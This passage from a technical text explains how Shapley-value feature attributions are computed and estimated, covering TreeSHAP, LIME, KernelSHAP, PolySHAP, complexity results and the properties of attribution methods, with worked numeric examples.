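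*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated samples. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the worked example, a random order gives feature 1 either 3 or 9 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 3. With 100 independent orders, the standard deviation of the average is 0.3, and with 10,000 it is 0.03. The estimate for feature 3 is exact after a single order because its contribution never varies.

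Sampling error doesn't affect the total. The contributions in every order sum to 11, so the estimates do too, even after one order. If feature 1 scores too high, feature 2 scores too low by the same amount. A user therefore can't tell whether the sample was large enough by checking that the scores add up to the prediction.

Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. The order 1, 2, 3 gives (3, 6, 2) and the order 3, 2, 1 gives (9, 0, 2), and their average is already the exact answer. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on this kind of paired sampling, shows that one order and its reverse are always enough when no more than two features interact at a time, because each feature in a pair then comes second exactly once. With three interacting features, the average is no longer exact. If we add the desk, the lamp and the book in that order and then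 in reverse, the book and the desk each receive the joint effect once, and the lamp never does.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps even with larger interactions. They split v into an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement (the features outside it), and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two. In the even part, whatever feature i adds when it joins a coalition S, it subtracts when it joins the other features outside S. Both contributions have the same Shapley weight, so they cancel, and the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. Evaluating each coalition together with its complement removes the even part, which would otherwise add noise.

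### TreeSHAP

Models made of decision trees allow a much faster exact calculation. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests on its features to a leaf, which holds the prediction. In the 2018 version of TreeSHAP, Lundberg, Erion and Lee handle an absent feature by following both branches wherever the tree tests that feature, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that took it. The masked output is the weighted average of the predictions at the leaves reached.

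Repeating the process for every coalition would take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and keeps track of all coalitions together. At each node, it stores a short record for every feature the tree has asked about on the way there:

- which feature it is
- the fraction z that continues down this path when the feature is absent, taken from the training rows
- the fraction o that continues when the feature is present, which is 1 if the input's own value leads this way and 0 if it does not

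The algorithm also stores a separate weight for each possible coalition size, because the Shapley weights depend on size. Each stored weight records the share of coalitions of that size that reaches the node. When the algorithm moves down a branch, it adds a feature to the record and updates the weights. If the tree splits on the same feature again, the algorithm removes the old entry before adding a combined one.

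At a leaf, the algorithm removes each feature from the record in turn to get W, the total weight with which coalitions of the other features reach the leaf. It then adds W × (o − z) × (leaf value) to that feature's score.

The fever-and-cough tree has four equally common leaves, with a value of 80 when both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. For the patient with both symptoms, only the leaf with 80 contributes to the scores. Fever has o = 1 and z = ½, and so does cough. To score fever, the algorithm considers coalitions with and without cough, each with a Shapley weight of ½. Cough contributes a factor of 1 when it is in the coalition and ½ when it is not, so W = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, and fever scores ¾ × (1 − ½) × 80 = 30. Cough also scores 30, and together they account for the whole increase from the average prediction of 20 to the patient's 80.

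For a model that adds up the outputs of many trees, TreeSHAP adds up each feature's scores across the trees. Its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. The direct method takes time proportional to TL2ⁿ. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

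### The two removal rules in TreeSHAP

Weighting branches by their training rows is fast, but it is neither the marginal nor the conditional rule. Suppose that in a sample of ten patients, four have both symptoms, four have neither, one has only a fever and one has only a cough. The predictions are as before, 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise, so the average is 32 and there are 48 points to divide. The results for a patient with both symptoms are:

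| Removal rule | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Branch weights, tree asks about fever first | 36 | 12 |
| Branch weights, tree asks about cough first | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal average | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional average | 24 | 24 |

The two trees make identical predictions, and the symptoms are interchangeable in both the data and the predictions. Yet each tree gives its first symptom three times the credit of its second, because the algorithm accounts for the correlation between them in only one direction. In the tree that asks about fever first, if only fever is present, the branch weights at the cough question come from patients with a fever, four in five of whom have a cough. If only cough is present, the weights at the fever question come from all ten patients, half of whom have a fever.

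*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can compute exact conditional values for decision trees in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

The other version of TreeSHAP computes marginal averages, using one row of reference data at a time as the baseline. Where the input and the reference row would take different branches, the algorithm follows the input's branch if the feature is present and the row's branch if it is absent. It averages the resulting scores over the rows, so the running time grows with the number of rows. This version gives each of the two symptoms a score of 24 in both trees. When comparing TreeSHAP scores from different sources, it helps to know which version produced them.

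### When exact computation is feasible

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* found that exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees when the features are independent. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

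Logistic regression is a simple model, but its marginal Shapley scores are intractable to compute when they explain the probability. On the log-odds scale the model is linear, so the scores follow directly from its coefficients. A user can therefore make the problem easy by explaining the log-odds instead, although the scores no longer divide up the probability.

The removal rule also affects how hard Shapley values are to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared fixed baselines, marginal averages and conditional averages. When a dataset supplies the feature distribution, Shapley values based on the first two can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, single trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. With conditional averages, the computation is NP-hard for the same models. If the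 trees instead vote on a class and the user wants to explain the winning class, the computation is hard under all three rules. For neural networks, it is hard even with a single fixed baseline.

These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies width as a central obstacle for binarized networks, a restricted type. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) exploits regularities in ordinary networks. Its algorithm starts with all coalitions in one group and computes lower and upper limits on the group's masked outputs. It then splits the group by whether a chosen feature is present, computes tighter limits for each half, and repeats the process. When a group's two limits meet, all its coalitions have the same output, so the algorithm can stop splitting it.

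On networks trained on tabular data, standard software that tries every coalition ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰ coalitions. The new algorithm found exact values for up to 2²⁵, taking a little over five minutes in the largest case. For a network with 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to bound each score to within 10% of the network's output. It also found exact values for an 8-by-8 grid of patches in an image of a digit, with 2⁶⁴ coalitions, in 34 seconds, because the output was constant across many of them. But it failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features alone doesn't predict whether the method will work.

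### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Exact values for larger problems also let researchers measure the error of an estimate. Many recent estimators fit a simple model to a sample of masked outputs and compute the Shapley values of that model. KernelSHAP does this with a linear model, and LeverageSHAP improves on KernelSHAP by choosing the sample better.

Witter and colleagues fit decision trees instead, in a method called Tree MSR. The trees learn to predict the masked output from the list of features present, and their Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. Because the trees are imperfect, the method then estimates the Shapley values of their errors by sampling and adds these to the trees' own values. A better fit leaves smaller errors to estimate by sampling.

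The table shows squared errors in units of 0.00001. The first column gives the average over eight datasets, relative to the size of the exact scores, with 40 masked outputs per feature. The second gives the error for DistilBERT, a small language model, on a text with 14 features and 1,440 masked outputs. The columns use different scales, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Estimator | Eight datasets (Witter and colleagues) | DistilBERT (Fumagalli and colleagues) |
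|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 148 | 62 |
| KernelSHAP | 88 | not tested |
| LeverageSHAP | 46 | 7.7 |
| Tree MSR | 14 | 3.1 |
| OddSHAP | not tested | 4.6 |

In the first column, permutation sampling is off by about 4% of the overall size of the scores and Tree MSR by about 1%. The comparison may favor Tree MSR, because for the four datasets with 30 or more features the model being explained was itself a forest of decision trees. When Boetius and colleagues tested Tree MSR on neural networks with up to 25 features, its accuracy varied widely between datasets.

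Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP fits only the odd part of the masked outputs. It did slightly worse than Tree MSR on DistilBERT but had the best average rank over eight test problems.

All these methods fix how they sample coalitions in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions as it goes. After each pair of masked outputs, it uses a statistical model to find the coalition and complement that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the Shapley values. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every sample size from 256 to 8,192, and it sometimes needed about half as many masked outputs as OddSHAP. It did less well on a language model classifying film reviews, where its average rank was between second and third at most sample sizes.

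Choosing coalitions also takes time, about 15 minutes for 8,192 masked outputs in the larger problems. Rundel and colleagues calculate that this time is worthwhile when computing one masked output takes a tenth of a second or more. At a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner.

### Large language models

Each masked output from a large language model takes a lot of computation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used permutation sampling to explain how language models classify financial records. Explaining one loan record with 21 features took about 440 model calls, roughly a fifth of the paper's estimate for KernelSHAP.

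Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, applied a sampling estimate to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated every video frame and every word as a feature, blacking out absent frames and replacing absent words with blank space. Computing time limited them to 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. In five of the six models, the video's share of the total contribution was consistently low compared with the shares of the question and the answer options. The shares are calculated from absolute scores, so sampling noise in many frames with near-zero scores would tend to raise the video's share. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the low shares, but the sixth model's result is harder to interpret because that model received the most frames, up to 180.

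When a language model samples its output at random, the same coalition can produce a different output each time. The output at the end of one step from the baseline to the full input may then differ from the output at the start of the next, so the scores may not sum to the difference they should explain. *llmSHAP* (2025) finds that storing the first output for each coalition and reusing it restores the guarantees of the Shapley value and saves time, though the scores then explain only one set of random outputs. Averaging several outputs for each coalition makes the scores more stable, but the sum can still be wrong if the method draws new outputs each time it needs a coalition.

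## Fitting a linear surrogate: LIME and KernelSHAP

Like some of the estimators just described, LIME fits a simple model to outputs on masked inputs, but it presents that model's coefficients as the explanation. With one choice of weights for the masked inputs, the same regression returns the Shapley values exactly.

### How LIME works

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise and that the software can switch on or off. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A mask z = (z₁, …, zₙ) records which parts are on (1) and which are off (0), so every mask corresponds to a coalition. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, the algorithm then takes five steps:

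1. Sample masks at random, drawing first how many parts to keep and then which ones.
2. Build each masked input, by deleting the absent words or greying out the absent superpixels, and run the model on it.
3. Give each mask a weight that falls with its distance from the full input.
4. Use the Lasso to select K parts, then fit a linear model to the masked outputs by weighted least squares, using only those parts.
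5. Report the K coefficients as the scores.

The linear model g(z) = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ is the surrogate. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) [v(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the sampled masks and v(z) is the masked output. The penalty Ω(g) is infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short. The weight π(z), known as the kernel, is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the full one. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as parts disappear.

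Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its 94% accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal a problem that LIME's explanations did. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

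The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which a list of superpixels cannot express.

### The running function under different kernels

The function f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂ has only eight masks, so we can use all of them instead of sampling. If they all have the same weight and there is no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. For feature 1 that is 7 − 1 = 6. The fitted surrogate is

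g(z) = −1.5 + 6z₁ + 3z₂ + 2z₃

The coefficients (6, 3, 2) are the Banzhaf values, which here equal the Shapley values. But the surrogate predicts 9.5 at the full input, where the model outputs 11, and −1.5 at the baseline, where the model outputs 0. It is off by 1.5 on all eight outputs, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the joint effect of 6.

Limiting the number of features makes the fit worse. With K = 2, the Lasso drops feature 3, the only feature whose contribution was certain, because its coefficient is the smallest. The remaining model predicts 8.5 at the full input.

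For tables of data, LIME's default kernel is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that are off and ν is the width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the default width as √(0.75n), which is 1.5 for three features. Applying this kernel to the eight masks, again without a penalty, gives these fits:

| Kernel | a₀ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Prediction at the full input |
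|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (very wide) | −1.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 9.5 |
| ν = 1.5 (default) | −1.85 | 6.33 | 3.33 | 2 | 9.81 |
| ν = 0.5 | −4.65 | 8.28 | 5.28 | 2 | 10.91 |
| Limit as ν shrinks to 0 | −6 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 11 |

As the kernel narrows, the full input and the three single removals come to dominate the fit. The surrogate has four adjustable numbers, so it can match those four outputs exactly, and its coefficients become the occlusion scores (9, 6, 2). Covert and colleagues list this narrow kernel among several that turn LIME's regression into another known method.

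For any kernel width, the coefficients are 3 + 6h, 6h and 2, where h is the weighted share of masks in which a given feature is on. h rises from ½ for a very wide kernel towards 1 for a very narrow one. Each of the two interacting features is credited with h times their joint effect of 6, because its partner is on in that share of the masks. The kernel width can therefore change the sign of a score. If the function began with −4x₁ instead of 3x₁, feature 1 would score −4 + 6h, which is −1 for a very wide kernel and approaches 2 for a very narrow one.

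LIME's standard software adds a small penalty on the squared coefficients when the user doesn't ask for feature selection. With a very narrow kernel, the weights become so small that this penalty dominates, and all the scores shrink towards zero instead of reaching the occlusion limit.

### Why LIME's scores vary

With many features, LIME has to sample masks, so two runs on the same prediction use different ones. Suppose we run LIME twice on the running function. The first run draws the full input and the three inputs with one feature removed, and returns (9, 6, 2). The second draws the baseline and the three inputs with only one feature present, and returns (3, 0, 2). *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this variation by repeating LIME on one image and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. For our two runs the correlation is 0.5, because features 2 and 3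 swap ranks.

Both surrogates fit their own four masks perfectly, so the user can't detect the problem from the quality of the fit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found something similar in 5,400 LIME explanations of random forests. Replacing numerical features with ranges changed the scores but left R², the usual measure of how well a regression fits, essentially constant.

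More samples reduce the noise. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's scores converge to within a chosen error once the number of samples exceeds a bound that grows with n⁵ · 2⁴ⁿ · e^(4/σ²), where n is the number of features and σ is the kernel width. For ten features, the factor 2⁴ⁿ alone is about a trillion. Narrowing the kernel from σ = 1 to σ = ½ multiplies the bound by about 160,000, because a narrow kernel gives most sampled masks almost no weight.

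The bound gives a sufficient number of samples, but far fewer may be enough. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with its default 5,000 samples on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the scores clustered around the values their theory predicts. Fixing the random seed, a remedy that *Green LIME* (2025) mentions, makes every run identical but doesn't improve accuracy, because every run reuses the same set of samples, which may be a poor one.

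Drawing more samples does not determine which kernel width to use. Garreau and von Luxburg found that some scores for a non-linear model trained on wine data changed sign as the width varied. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. But a wide kernel gives masks that remove most of the input nearly as much weight as masks that remove little, so the surrogate describes the model's behaviour over a large region and is hardly local. *Green LIME* points out that a strongly curved model needs a narrow kernel, but that the curvature can vary between inputs and the user seldom knows it.

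Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the default kernel's width has no effect on the scores for a linear model. Feature 3 likewise scores 2 in every row of the table above. This result depends on how LIME measures distance. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg studied a variant that weights samples by their actual distance from the input instead of by the number of features that are off. They applied it to f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further features that the function ignores. At a width of 1, the two relevant features scored about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes have equal magnitude. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's score vanished.

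For tabular data, LIME's scores also depend on how it turns features into on/off parts. It divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with equal numbers of training rows. A feature counts as "on" when its sampled value falls in the same bin as the input's value. Two inputs that share all their bins therefore get the same scores, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. The scores can also change considerably when a small change in the input moves a feature across a bin boundary.

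For a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times the gap between the mean of the input's bin and the average mean of the other bins. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 3, values spread evenly from −10 to 10, and an input value of 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, and the score is 10. With five bins, it falls in the middle bin, whose mean and the average mean of the other bins are both 0, so the score is 0. Garreau and von Luxburg call this cancellation undesirable, since changing the bins can give a score of 0 to a feature that the model uses. The score of 10 is no better, because the input is 1 above the feature's average of 0 and so contributes 3 × 1 = 3 relative to that average.

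LIME draws each feature's value independently, so it can produce unrealistic inputs, as marginal averages do. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this as one of LIME's main limitations, along with the choice of width and the variation between runs.

### One additive form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's surrogate has the same form as the results of several methods that involve no regression:

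g(z) = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ

Here a₀ is the output with nothing present, and each present feature adds its own fixed amount. They found this form in six methods: LIME; DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through a neural network; and three earlier methods based on the Shapley value. One of these retrains the model on every subset of features, while the other two, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence, estimate Shapley values by sampling.

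Any list of scores fits this form once we add an intercept, including all four candidate lists from the first worked example. The form was useful to Lundberg and Lee because it let them ask which such explanation has certain desirable properties. One is additivity, which requires g to match the model's output at the full input. LIME's surrogate for the running function lacks this property because it predicts 9.5 there instead of 11.

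### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee then looked for the settings that would make LIME's regression return the Shapley values. They drop the penalty Ω, keep the squared error, and give each coalition S the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. For the empty coalition and the full one, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite and the surrogate must match both outputs exactly:

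- a₀ = v(none)
- a₀ + a₁ + … + aₙ = v(all)

Software can build these two constraints into the regression. It can also replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes.

Unlike LIME's kernel, this one ignores how close a mask is to the input. It is symmetric, so a mask with one feature on gets the same weight as a mask with one feature off. It also gives much more weight to very small and very large coalitions than to mid-sized ones. With 20 features, a coalition of one has about 49,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten.

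In the running function, n = 3 and all six coalitions between the empty and the full one have the weight ⅓. The constraints set a₀ = 0 and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 11. The surrogate's prediction for features 2 and 3 together is then 11 − a₁, and the masked output is 2, so this coalition pulls a₁ towards 9. Feature 1 alone has the output 3, which pulls a₁ towards 3. Treating the other coalitions in the same way, the regression minimises

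(a₁ − 3)² + (a₁ − 9)² + a₂² + (a₂ − 6)² + 2(a₃ − 2)²

The best value for each feature is the midpoint of its two targets, which gives 6, 3 and 2. These already add up to 11.

When three features interact, the midpoints no longer have the right sum. In the study-room example, the book's targets are 3 and 5, and the desk and the lamp each have targets of 0 and 2. The midpoints 4, 1 and 1 sum to 6, but the output is 5. The constraint lowers each midpoint by ⅓. The results are the Shapley values, 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp.

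The general proof compares features in pairs. To simplify, let v(none) = 0. We set the derivative of the weighted error with respect to each coefficient to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the fixed total. Subtracting the equation for feature j from the equation for feature i leaves only the coalitions that contain one of the two but not both:

aᵢ − aⱼ = Σ [ v(T with i) − v(T with j) ] / [ (n − 1) · C(n − 2, |T|) ]

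The sum runs over all coalitions T that contain neither feature. This step uses the weights 1/C(n − 2, |S| − 1). *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) shows that these give the same kernel up to a constant factor.

The Shapley formula gives the same difference. The term v(T with i) has a plus sign in i's value, where i joins T, and a minus sign in j's value, where j joins T with i. Subtracting j's value from i's therefore adds the two weights, which sum to |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, the factor in the sum above. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values thus have the same pairwise differences, and since they also have the same total, they are identical.

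*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) gives a different proof that the regression recovers the Shapley values. Both the regression solution and the Shapley formula are linear in the masked outputs, so they only need to be shown to agree when one coalition has output 1 and all the others have output 0. The result is older than SHAP, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues credit it to 1988 work by Charnes and colleagues.

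The regression saves model runs only when we fit it to a sample of the 2ⁿ coalitions. Every masked output then helps to estimate all n scores, whereas each output helps with at most two when we average marginal contributions directly.

Exact additivity also makes the surrogate less accurate overall at predicting masked outputs. KernelSHAP's surrogate for the running function, 6z₁ + 3z₂ + 2z₃, matches four of the eight outputs but misses the other four by 3, while the fit with equal weights misses every output by 1.5. The equal-weight surrogate has half the total squared error, but it does not account for the 11 units that the user wanted to divide.

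### PolySHAP and paired sampling

When features interact, a linear surrogate fits the masked outputs imperfectly, and in a small sample this misfit turns into errors in the scores. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add terms for groups of features to the regression. The coefficient c_S of a group S counts only when all its members are on. After the fit, each feature receives its own coefficient and an equal part of the coefficient of every group it belongs to:

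scoreᵢ = aᵢ + Σ c_S / |S|

With pair terms, the fit to the running function is exact. The single coefficients are 3, 0 and 2, and the coefficient of the pair {1, 2} is 6. Splitting that 6 equally between inputs 1 and 2 gives the scores (6, 3, 2). Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that the scores converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows to include all coalitions, whichever groups the user adds.

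The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. Fifteen features have 105 pairs and 455 triples, while 101 features have 5,050 pairs and 166,650 triples. The regression needs more masked outputs than it has terms, so for large problems the user can include only a small selection of the triples.

PolySHAP also helps explain why KernelSHAP works better when each coalition is sampled together with its complement, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proposed. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that, if the paired samples are varied enough to determine every pair coefficient, plain KernelSHAP returns exactly the same scores as PolySHAP with all pair terms. KernelSHAP thus gets the benefit of the pair terms without fitting them, and it can run on samples that are too small to fit them.

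With paired sampling, PolySHAP therefore improves the estimates only when it includes triples, and the gain depends on the model. In a later comparison by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, adding triples on a tabular problem with 15 features cut the average squared error to about a thousandth of LeverageSHAP's. On the language model DistilBERT, PolySHAP with triples and LeverageSHAP had almost the same error.

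In their experiments, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco also found that paired fits with triples gave the same scores as paired fits with groups of up to four. They conjectured that the pattern holds for every odd group size, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues proved it.

*Shapley Values* proves that pairing helps KernelSHAP in large samples, but pairing does not always help other estimators. *Adalina* (2026) shows that, for a related family of estimators, pairing reduces the error only if the values it uses for a coalition and its complement have a positive average product. That product equals the square of the even part minus the square of the odd part, so the even part must be larger. Otherwise there is little noise to remove, and using two model runs for each pair can make the estimate worse.

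### Each method as a neighbourhood and a loss

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion can all be written as the same regression with different weights. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this idea to methods that use gradients. In their framework, an explanation is the simple model g that minimises an expected loss around the input x:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

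The random change ξ turns x into a nearby input, and the distribution of ξ defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f there. It must be zero across the neighbourhood exactly when the two functions agree on it, although for losses based on gradients they may differ by a constant. With a linear g, eight methods fit this description:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match |
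|---|---|---|
| LIME | Masked inputs, weighted towards the full input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Masked inputs, with the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Outputs |
| C-LIME | The input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from zero to the input | Gradients |
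| Gradient × Input | The end of that line nearest the input | Gradients |

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so when it is fitted to a set of gradients by squared error, its gradient is their average. This average is SmoothGrad if the gradients are taken at noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients if they are taken along the straight line from a baseline to the input.

Methods in different rows can still produce the same or similar explanations. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use different losses, but Agarwal and colleagues had already proved that they converge to the same explanation. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's score for a superpixel resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. The framework does not cover some methods, including DeepLIFT, one of Lundberg and Lee's six.

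### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove that no explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood. Let G be the set of allowed simple models, and let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can achieve over the whole input space. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its loss reaches at least d(f, G) at some point. The theorem holds for any valid loss, any class G and any first neighbourhood.

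Since g* is in G, its worst loss over all inputs is at least d(f, G), and we can choose a second neighbourhood that contains the input where that worst loss occurs. If f is also in G, then d(f, G) = 0 and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least zero.

If we treat the eight masked inputs of the running function as the whole input space, every linear surrogate is off by at least 1.5 on at least one of them. The equal-weight fit is never off by more than 1.5. The occlusion surrogate matches six outputs exactly, including those for the full input and all the single removals, but it predicts −6 at the baseline, where the output is 0.

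The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may lie far from x, in a region that no user cares about. It doesn't imply that two sensible neighbourhoods must conflict, though they do for the running function. The gradient at the input is (15, 6, 2). It correctly predicts that raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.15, but it also predicts that removing feature 1 lowers the output by 15, when the true drop is 9. Occlusion gives the correct drop for the removal but mispredicts the effect of the small change.

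Han and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They altered the features each method ranked least important and scored the method higher if the prediction changed less. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. Methods built on removing features will thus tend to score well on a benchmark that removes features, whatever their other merits.

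Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a test they call model recovery, in which the explanation should return the coefficients of f if f is linear. For continuous features, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the three that pass for continuous data, along with a version of Integrated Gradients that leaves out the multiplication. For binary data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

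They also show that masks can miss a model's behaviour between the baseline and the input. If f is a sine wave that is zero at both points, f returns zero under every mask, however much it oscillates in between.

The recovery test assumes that the user wants a copy of the model, but someone who wants to divide a prediction among its features has reason to prefer the methods that fail the test. With a baseline of zero, a coefficient times the feature's value equals the feature's contribution to a linear model's output, while the coefficient alone is a rate of change. A loan applicant would need the product to see how much their income contributed to the score, and the coefficient to see how a slightly higher income would affect the decision.

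## Additivity, consistency and the other properties

Different rules for dividing a prediction among its features can give different results. Game theorists faced the same problem in dividing money, so they listed properties that a division should have and worked out which rules have them. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP in the same way, claiming that, for a given set of masked outputs, only one additive method has three desirable properties. Their argument is nearly right, but it requires a fourth property, which is harder to defend for predictions than for money.

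### Six properties

Each property is a condition on the scores a₁, …, aₙ, given the masked outputs v. N is the set of all features, and v′ and w are the masked outputs of other models.

| Property | Condition | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | a₁ + … + aₙ = v(N) − v(none) | The Shapley values of the running function, 6, 3 and 2, sum to 11 |
| Missingness | If xᵢ′ = 0, then aᵢ = 0, where xᵢ′ is 1 if the input contains feature i and 0 if it does not | A word that does not occur in a film review scores 0 |
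| Null feature | If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then aᵢ = 0 | Feature 3 scores 0 in 6x₁²x₂ |
| Symmetry | If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S containing neither, then aᵢ = aⱼ | Features 1 and 2 score the same in 6x₁²x₂ |
| Linearity | aᵢ(αv + βw) = αaᵢ(v) + βaᵢ(w) | Feature 1 scores 3 in 3x₁ + 2x₃ and 3 in 6x₁²x₂, so it scores 6 in their sum |
| Consistency | If v′(S with i) − v′(S) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S) for every S, then aᵢ(v′) ≥ aᵢ(v) | If the 6 in the running function becomes 8, the score of feature 1 does not fall |

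"Additivity" has two meanings in this literature. Here it means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and game theorists call efficiency. Shapley's additivity axiom requires that the scores for the sum of two games, v + w, equal the scores for v plus the scores for w. We call that linearity, which also covers multiples. Occlusion satisfies linearity but not additivity. It gives (3, 0, 2) for 3x₁ + 2x₃ and (6, 6, 0) for 6x₁²x₂, and these lists add up to its scores for the whole function, (9, 6, 2). But those scores sum to 17, while the output is 11.

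Missingness and the null-feature property both require an attribution of zero, but for different reasons. A null feature never changes the model's output, whatever other features are present, while a missing feature may strongly affect the output for other inputs but is absent from the one being explained. With a fixed baseline, switching on a feature whose input value equals its baseline value changes nothing, so a rule with the null-feature property also has missingness.

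Consistency implies that a feature's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. If a feature has the same marginal contributions in two models, applying consistency in both directions shows that each score is at least as large as the other, so the two scores must be equal.

### Which methods have them

This table has two columns for LIME. The idealised version uses every mask, the default kernel for tabular data, and no penalty or feature selection. The version used in practice samples masks and keeps only K features.

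| Property | Occlusion | Shapley | Banzhaf | LIME, idealised | LIME, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Missingness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first four methods agree on so many properties because each averages a feature's marginal contributions, with fixed weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. A feature whose marginal contributions are all zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution cannot fall if none of its marginal contributions falls. Idealised LIME takes such an average because its default kernel multiplies the weight of a mask by the same factor for every absent feature. Its coefficient for feature i is the average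 of v(S with i) − v(S), with weight h^|S| (1 − h)^(n−1−|S|) on each coalition S, where h is, as before, the weighted share of masks with a given feature on.

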